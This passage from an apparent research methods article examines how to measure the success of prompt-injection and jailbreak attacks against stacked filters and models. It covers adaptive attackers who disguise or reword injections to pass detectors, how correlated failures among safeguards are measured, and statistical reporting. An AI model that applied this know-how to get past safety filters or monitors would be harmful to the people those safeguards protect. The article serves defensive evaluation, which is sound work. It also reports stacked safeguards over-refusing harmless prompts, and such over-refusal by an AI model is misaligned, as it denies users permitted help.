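The paper's highest figure, the 30% its formula gives when r is 1, is also impossible given the paper's own inputs. Only 5% of attacks get past human review, so at most 5% can get past all four layers, however strongly the layers' failures are correlated.

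The 5% is doubtful too, because the paper justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most of the cases flagged to them. If none of the other layers flags an attack, a reviewer may never see it. Human review would then add no protection against such attacks, and the estimate would be the product of the other three rates, 0.9%, which is 20 times the original.

Patil calls for measurements of how the layers' failures correlate. In a simulation, a partly different set of four layers that didn't include human review missed about 27% of adversarial scenarios overall but caught every gradually escalating attack. Even a measured rate for one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another. The simulated attackers followed prepared scenarios and didn't adapt to the defences.

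### Goals as the unit of analysis

Attack text written for one system may be unsuited to another. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing methods of planting hostile documents worked much less well when the system split documents into chunks and reranked the results. A method designed for such pipelines succeeded more often. Testing only documents made with the older methods would make chunking and reranking look more protective than they are against an attacker who knows about them.

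The potential outcomes defined earlier describe a fixed text. An adaptive attacker writes a different text for each filter, so what stays the same is the goal, along with the attacker's knowledge and number of tries. For each goal, let X(f) be the text that the attacker would submit against filter f. Let S(f, x) be 1 if filter f passes text x, and let Y(x) be 1 if the model complies with x when it arrives. The end-to-end success rate becomes

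P(S(f, X(f)) = 1 and Y(X(f)) = 1), over goals.

When attackers adapt, changing the filter changes both which texts would pass and which texts attackers submit. The new texts can raise or lower compliance even though the model is the same and receives no information about the filter.

Suppose an attacker can write each goal in a plain or a disguised version, knows the average success rate of each, and submits the version with the higher rate. Model A still obeys 60% of plain texts and 10% of disguised ones. Within each type, whether a text passes the filter is independent of whether the model obeys it.

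| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success of plain versions | 6% | 6% |
| End-to-end success of disguised versions | 8% | 1% |
| Version the attacker submits | Disguised | Plain |
| Conditional compliance rate | 10% | 60% |
| End-to-end rate with the adaptive attacker | 8% | 6% |
| End-to-end rate with a fixed half-and-half mix | 7% | 3.5% |

Replacing filter 1 with filter 2 halves the end-to-end rate with the fixed mix, but cuts it by only a quarter against the adaptive attacker. The conditional rate rises from 10% to 60%, entirely because the attacker stops using disguises.

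Some of the earlier results still hold when attackers adapt, and others need a narrower reading.

| Earlier result | With adaptive attackers |
|---|---|
| End-to-end rate = pass rate × conditional rate | Still exact within one test of one filter |
| Selection gap and worst-case bounds | Still valid for the texts written for that filter |
| Mediation effects of two fixed versions | Still valid for those versions, but don't predict which one attackers will use |
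| Effect among always-passing attacks | Can be defined for goals, but includes the effect of the new text |
| Instrumental-variable estimate | No longer valid, because the filter also affects compliance through the text |
| A stricter threshold never lets more through | True for each text, but not necessarily for each goal |

In the example, the effect among goals that pass both filters is +50 points if passing and compliance are independent across goals. This effect comes entirely from changing the filter, since the model did not change. A live test that randomly assigns incoming attacks to filters would miss it unless attackers had time to learn which filter they faced and respond.

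The last row of the table depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. A stricter threshold could never help an attacker who always found the best possible text, but it might help one with a limited search if the filter pushed the search towards a better text that it would otherwise have missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found something similar with a safeguard that queries the model on several altered copies of a prompt. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 15% of the time with no safeguard and 50% of the time when written against this safeguard. In one run, the undefended model also complied with 42% of the prompts written against the safeguard. Part of the increase may come from extra searching, since the attacks on safeguards started from the prompts that the undefended search had produced.

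### Three estimands for a stack of safeguards

The opposite selection gaps described earlier come from prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran through every safeguard. They mainly study whether separate safeguards fail together, and they distinguish three estimands.

| Estimand | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, separate attacks | The harmful request, with a new prompt for each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same request past each safeguard? |
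| Same input | The exact prompt | Do the safeguards fail on the same prompt? |
| Assembled stack | The whole pipeline, which the attacker targets directly | How often does an attack on the deployed system succeed? |

The correlation identity applies when both stages receive the same input, and none of the three quantities determines the others. Suppose one filter blocks every plain text and another blocks every disguised one. An attacker could get any request past either filter alone by choosing whether to disguise it, but no single text would pass both.

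The stack had seven safeguards: a filter that looks for improbable text, a statistic for unusual tokens, a guard model, two probes of the model's activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the safeguard that compares responses to altered copies. The researchers ran the separate attacks described earlier in three independent runs, with Vicuna as the main target and Llama-2 as the second.

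Attacks on the undefended Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time. The guard reduced this rate to 3%, and the altered-copies safeguard reduced it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference.

Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard, the correlation between successful attacks on the same requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not clear evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.620. Five pairs exceeded that figure, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

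Differences in difficulty between requests can produce this pattern. Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the rest. Two independent attempts at the same request would both succeed 41% of the time, rather than the 25% found by multiplying their average success rates, and their outcomes would have a correlation of 0.64. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. On Llama-2, the reduction was 34%.

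The safeguards seem to fail together mostly because some requests are easier than others, not because the safeguards share a flaw. Either way, multiplying the separate attack success rates against each safeguard gives too low a forecast, because the product ignores the correlation.

### Why separate tests understated the risk

The guard stopped so many attacks that too few succeeded against the full stack for a useful comparison, so the researchers also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards. The first row below is a product calculated from those six safeguards' separate results on Vicuna.

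| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Product of the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Requests on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attack on the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

The product is far too low partly because each of the six rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times. Counting the requests on which all six attacks succeeded avoids that error and accounts for differences in difficulty between requests, but the result is still 10 points below the measured rate. For four stacks of two safeguards, this method's estimates were also too low, by 7 to 9 points. On Llama-2, it predicted 1.3% for the six-safeguard stack, but the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time.

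Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests can't detect. Based on their figures, chance in the attack search also seems to play a large part. Two runs that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67%, even with no safeguard. For the two probes, which blocked few or none of the attacks on Vicuna, the separate attacks both succeeded on 67% of requests, while an attack on the pair succeeded on 75%. Requiring several separate searches to succeed therefore counts failures due to chance as protection.

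Interactions between safeguards are easier to see with harmless prompts, because no attacker is searching for prompts that get through. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused a combined 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or input, which can affect later stages.

Separate tests can also overstate the risk. They would do so for the pair of filters in which one blocks plain texts and the other blocks disguised texts, because each fails when tested alone but the two together stop everything.

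The choice of attack mattered as much as the method of combining rates. A second family of attacks tried about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts per request as the first. Its success rate on Vicuna was 22% without the guard and 19% with it, while the first family's fell from 74% to 3%. Applying the first family's ratio (3/74, or about 4%) to the second family would have given a forecast of 1%, about a twentieth of the measured rate.

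The age and small size of the two targets limit these results too. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because they needed a model on which attacks often succeed. On Llama-2, the correlation between two undefended runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too much for a useful comparison with the safeguards. The method would be even less informative on models that resist nearly all attacks. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks, not hostile documents. It is good evidence that multiplying rates can fail badly, but it does not estimate the error for current systems.

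### Does text that passes the filter lose its effect?

If rewriting an attack to pass a filter also makes the model less likely to obey it, a high pass rate overstates the danger. *Confidently Wrong* tested this with 91 injections. The author had a language model reword each one and kept the version that a detector scored as least suspicious, then gave Qwen2.5-3B both the originals and the rewrites.

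| | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that passed the detector | 59% | 65% |
| Rewrites that passed | 99% | 87% |
| Compliance with all originals | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Compliance with all rewrites | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| New pass rate × old compliance rate | 38% | 33% |
| Rewrites that passed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Multiplying the new pass rate by the old compliance rate gives an estimate that is more than twice the real success rate for Prompt-Guard-2 and twice the real rate for ProtectAI-v2. If passing and compliance were roughly independent for the original attacks, the originals would have succeeded end to end about 23% and 25% of the time, respectively, so rewriting made the attacks less successful overall. A more careful attacker would check that the rewritten text still worked and keep the original when it was better. *Confidently Wrong* therefore treats its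 success rates for rewritten attacks as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

The evidence from newer models is less clear. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) planted false claims in material that AI agents read during simulated business tasks, such as a made-up refund policy in a customer's evidence. They rewrote the attacks to evade a test detector, then tried them on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, behind a separate filter that removes suspicious passages. The rewriting lowered the test detector's detection rate by 25 to 40 points, depending on the type of claim, but changed the attacks' success rate behind the filter by at most about 3 points. The success rate fell for two of the six types.

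For attacks that directly stated the attacker's objective, the share that evaded the test detector rose from 1% to 26%, while success behind the filter rose only from 1.7% to 2.4%. The rewritten attacks may have been less persuasive, or the filter may have caught many that the test detector missed. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but either would invalidate a forecast that used the test detector's pass rate.

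More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when an attack's wording becomes complicated. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave Claude models benchmark questions with and without 28 kinds of jailbreak. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Some jailbreaks that often evaded Anthropic's classifiers still reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. The most evasive one got past the classifiers in 92–100% of tests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and its more evasive variants reduced accuracy no more than its less evasive ones. The study measures the quality of answers, not how often a model complies, but it is evidence against assuming that evasion always weakens an attack.

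A capable model that understands a disguised request may also recognize that it is dangerous. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested this without an upstream filter, by rewording requests about household hazards to avoid naming the dangerous object. Of the scenes each model had refused with the original wording, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still refused 92–100% after the rewording, while GPT-6 Luna refused 36% and Kimi K3 refused 17%. The stronger models found the unnamed object in the image, while the weaker ones followed the vague instruction. Because the same rewording can leave one model's compliance almost unchanged and greatly increase another's, the compliance rate for reworded attacks has to be measured on the model that will receive them.

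## How should such an evaluation be designed and reported?

A tester who controls the pipeline can avoid most of the problems described so far by sending the same fixed set of attacks both through the filter and directly to the model. Some choices can bias the results if the tester makes them after seeing which attacks pass.

### The order of work

1. Name the decision and the estimand. Write down which rate the decision needs, for which attacks, and what counts as compliance.
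2. Fix the attack population before seeing which attacks pass. List the goals, the types of attack and the share of each. A tester who swaps blocked attacks for ones that pass is adding a second filter.
3. Log every stage's decision for every attack. Where possible, run the later stages on attacks that an earlier stage blocked, to show which stages catch the same attacks.
4. Deliver every attack directly to the model, in a stated position among stated documents, and use the passing attacks to check that direct delivery matches natural delivery.
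5. Run the assembled pipeline on the same attacks. Take the end-to-end success rate from this run, because multiplying separately measured rates can miss interactions between stages.
6. Repeat the runs wherever a stage is random, including the judge.
7. Run a separate adaptive test, in which testers write new attacks for this particular pipeline.

If an outside tester can't do steps 3 and 4, the direct-delivery rate can only be bounded.

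The first step follows general advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also advises evaluators to document any later change to the protocol. It excludes red-team testing, but this advice applies there too.

The adaptive test's results need to be reported separately because its attacks come from a different population. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, shows how much the results can differ. Testers used a random subset of user tasks to write new attacks against an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then measured success on the held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.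 Holding out tasks matters because an attack may do unusually well on the few tasks it was tuned on.

### The record of each run

The tester should keep one row for every run, including runs where the filter blocked the attack.

| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An identifier shared by all wordings of the same goal | Grouping and pairing attacks |
| Version | The exact text and its attack family | Calculating rates by type |
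| Filter and threshold | The version and settings of each stage | Comparing filters |
| Pass decision | Each stage's score and decision | Finding the right denominator |
| Context position | The attack's place, the documents around it, and whether delivery was natural or direct | Checking direct delivery |
| Model version | The exact version, instructions and temperature | Attributing a change to the model |
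| Compliance judgment | The response, the verdict, and the judge's version and settings | Rescoring later |
| Random seed | The seed for each random stage, where available | Replaying the run |

An evaluation should record the filter's pass decision in its own field, because otherwise a blocked attack looks the same as a refused one. SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues, hides attacks among the files an AI agent uses for an ordinary task. In one case, a safety gate run by the model's provider stopped the agent before it finished. The benchmark recorded "attack not observed", the same result it would give an agent that had read the attack and ignored it.

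Totals can't replace these rows. In *SearchInject*, the defence reduced exposure to hostile pages by 78 points with the keyword-based retriever. The 95% interval is about 16 points either way, partly because calculating a narrower one would require the original results for each query, which weren't available. The paper also lists what an exact replay would need, including the fitted filter, the raw scores, and the rankings before and after filtering.

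### How precise are the rates?

Filter 2 in the running example passes 100 of 1,000 attacks, and model A obeys 35 of those. For a rate p measured on n independent attacks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The conditional compliance rate of 35% has a margin of error of 9.3 points. Under direct delivery the rate is also 35%, but the margin is only 3 points because all 1,000 attacks count. To measure the conditional rate to within 3 points, the tester would have to attempt about 9,700 attacks.

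These margins treat the 1,000 attacks as a random sample from a wider population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test items from performance on the wider population of similar items. If the tester cares only about these exact attacks, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the runs, and a fully deterministic pipeline has none. Most evaluations are meant to generalize to other attacks, so they need the wider margins.

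The formula fails when there are no successes. Suppose a stricter filter passes only 20 of the 1,000 attacks and the model obeys none. The formula gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never complies. A better method is to find the compliance rate at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 13.9%.

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit for the conditional rate. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the same method gives an end-to-end limit of 0.3%. The results would therefore be good evidence that the system resists these attacks, but weak evidence that the model does.

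Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual confidence interval formula on simulated data. With 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that never shrinks to zero width. For 35 successes out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 26% to 45%.

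SkillSafetyBench shows how small the denominator can get. Jin and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded among cases where the agent fully completed the user's task. Cases are selected by task success rather than by an upstream filter, but the statistical problem is the same. For the agent Claude Code running the model MiniMax-M2.7, the reported rate is 100% for a group of attacks that corrupt or leak the agent's output. The agent completed the task in only three of the 27 cases in that group, and the attack succeeded in all three, which gives an exact 95% interval of 29% to 100%. Over all 27 cases, the attack succeeded in 10, or 37%. Jin and colleagues give these counts and warn readers about this result, but the percentage would be badly misleading if quoted alone.

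### Attacks that share a goal

A collection of 1,000 attacks often contains far fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose it has 100 goals, each in ten wordings. If a model obeys one wording of a goal, it will probably obey others, so each extra wording adds less information than a new goal would. With m wordings per goal and a correlation r between their outcomes, the margin grows by a factor of

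√(1 + (m − 1) × r).

If r is 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the direct-delivery margin rises from 3 points to 5.7. The effect can be larger in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

The tester can estimate a confidence interval without a formula by resampling goals. The tester draws 100 goals at random from the 100 in the collection, allowing repeats, keeps every attack belonging to each goal drawn, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval. For a conditional rate, each draw should include the blocked attacks too, because the number that pass the filter is also uncertain.

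To generalize to new attack families, the tester would resample families instead. This works poorly with only seven or eight families. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for grouped data also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Reporting each family's rate separately is better than relying on one interval for all of them.

### Differences measured on the same attacks

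Testing two filters or models on the same attacks produces a pair of outcomes for each attack. The confidence interval for the difference should be calculated from the differences within these pairs, because treating the two rates as independent ignores how the outcomes are related.

Behind filter 1, model A obeys 70 of the 1,000 attempted attacks. Behind filter 2, it obeys 35, all of which also succeed behind filter 1. The other 35 attacks succeed only behind filter 1, so the end-to-end rate falls by 3.5 points. If b attacks succeed only under the first condition and c only under the second, the standard error of the difference is

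√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 35, c = 0 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.1 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from different attacks would give 1.9 points.

Miller expects pairing to narrow the interval in most comparisons of models, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Models A and B are an exception, since A mostly obeys plain attacks and B mostly obeys disguised ones. The paired margin is still the correct one for their 10-point difference under direct delivery, although it is slightly wider than the unpaired margin (4.1 points rather than 4.0) if their responses are independent within each type.

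Testing several filters, models and attack families also produces many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

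### Why repeated draws matter

A single run can be misleading even when the attacks and the model stay the same. Jin and colleagues ran the same agent three times on 60 cases. The total number of successful attacks was fairly stable, at 25, 25 and 29, but in one group of ten cases the counts were 2, 6 and 6.

The judge can be another source of randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four automated jailbreak methods on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They judged the results with a safety classifier, first counting an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, then only after ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, so the drop came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts.

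A single verdict from a judge may overstate an attack's success, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can understate it. A judge that recognizes a truly harmful response 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Repetition measures the judge's consistency, but checking its accuracy requires human labels. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. For a filtered pipeline, that sample should include the model's responses to blocked attacks when they are sent to it directly.

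Repeated attempts can also raise a success rate. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate over five hijacking tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Evaluators should therefore report whether an attack counts as a success when it works on a single attempt, on any of several attempts, or on all of them.

Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured.

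With n attacks and K runs of each, the variance of the average compliance rate is

(variance between attacks + average variance within an attack / K) / n.

In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance within an item is twice the variance between items. Running every item twice cuts the total variance by a third, while doubling the number of items cuts it by half with the same number of runs. Adding new attacks is therefore better than repeating old ones, if the tester can get them. The tester still needs repeats to estimate how often each attack passes a random filter.

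Repeated runs of the same prompt don't count as new attacks when calculating a confidence interval. Monteuuis and colleagues treat five runs of each prompt as independent, which gives them a sample of 5,000. They give the number of prompts as 1,000 in one place and describe a ten-prompt set in another. At a success rate of 50%, a sample of 5,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If repeated runs of a prompt always gave the same result, ten prompts would give an interval from 24% to 76%.

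### A model results table

The table covers the two filters and two models of the running example. Each cell gives the successes, the denominator, the rate and a 95% Wilson interval, assuming that every attack has a different goal.

| Rate | Attacks it describes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-delivery compliance | All 1,000: 500 plain, 500 disguised | 350/1,000 = 35% (32–38%) | 250/1,000 = 25% (22–28%) |
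| End-to-end success, filter 1 | All 1,000 | 70/1,000 = 7% (5.6–8.8%) | 130/1,000 = 13% (11–15%) |
| Conditional compliance, filter 1 | The 450 that pass: 50 plain, 400 disguised | 70/450 = 15.6% (12–19%) | 130/450 = 28.9% (25–33%) |
| End-to-end success, filter 2 | All 1,000 | 35/1,000 = 3.5% (2.5–4.8%) | 25/1,000 = 2.5% (1.7–3.7%) |
| Conditional compliance, filter 2 | The 100 that pass: 50 plain, 50 disguised | 35/100 = 35% (26–45%) | 25/100 = 25% (18–34%) |

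A's advantage behind filter 1 is clear from the intervals. B's one-point advantage behind filter 2 is smaller than the paired margin of about 1.3 points, so the end-to-end rates don't show which model is better there. The difference between the models is much clearer under direct delivery, and that result also applies to filter 2 because it passes the same mix of attacks. The adaptive test would need a separate table that uses goals as the denominator and states the number of attempts allowed per goal.

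### How to spot a selected denominator

Readers of other people's evaluations rarely get a table like this. Several signs suggest that a rate covers only some of the attempted attacks:

- The denominator is smaller than the number of attempts, or it changes from row to row.
- The definition of the metric includes a word such as "retrieved", "stored", "exposed" or "valid".
- The paper gives percentages without counts, especially 0%, 50% or 100% for a small category.
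- There is a success rate for attacks that reached the model, but no pass rate or end-to-end rate.
- A defence that acts only before the model seems to change how often the model complies.
- The authors chose the attacks because they had already passed an earlier stage, as in the 104-case follow-up in *SearchInject*. The denominator then equals the number of attacks tested, so only the description of the method reveals the selection.

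SkillSafetyBench's results for completed tasks show the first sign, because every agent faced the same 155 cases but the number completed ranges from 27 to 66. Attacks on the agent Codex succeeded in 12 of 27 completed tasks (44%) when it ran MiniMax-M2.7 and in 23 of 66 (35%) when it ran GPT-5.5. Over all 155 cases the order reverses, with 34% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 42% for GPT-5.5. The two completed-task rates are too imprecise to show which model is more vulnerable when it completes the task, and they cover different sets of cases.
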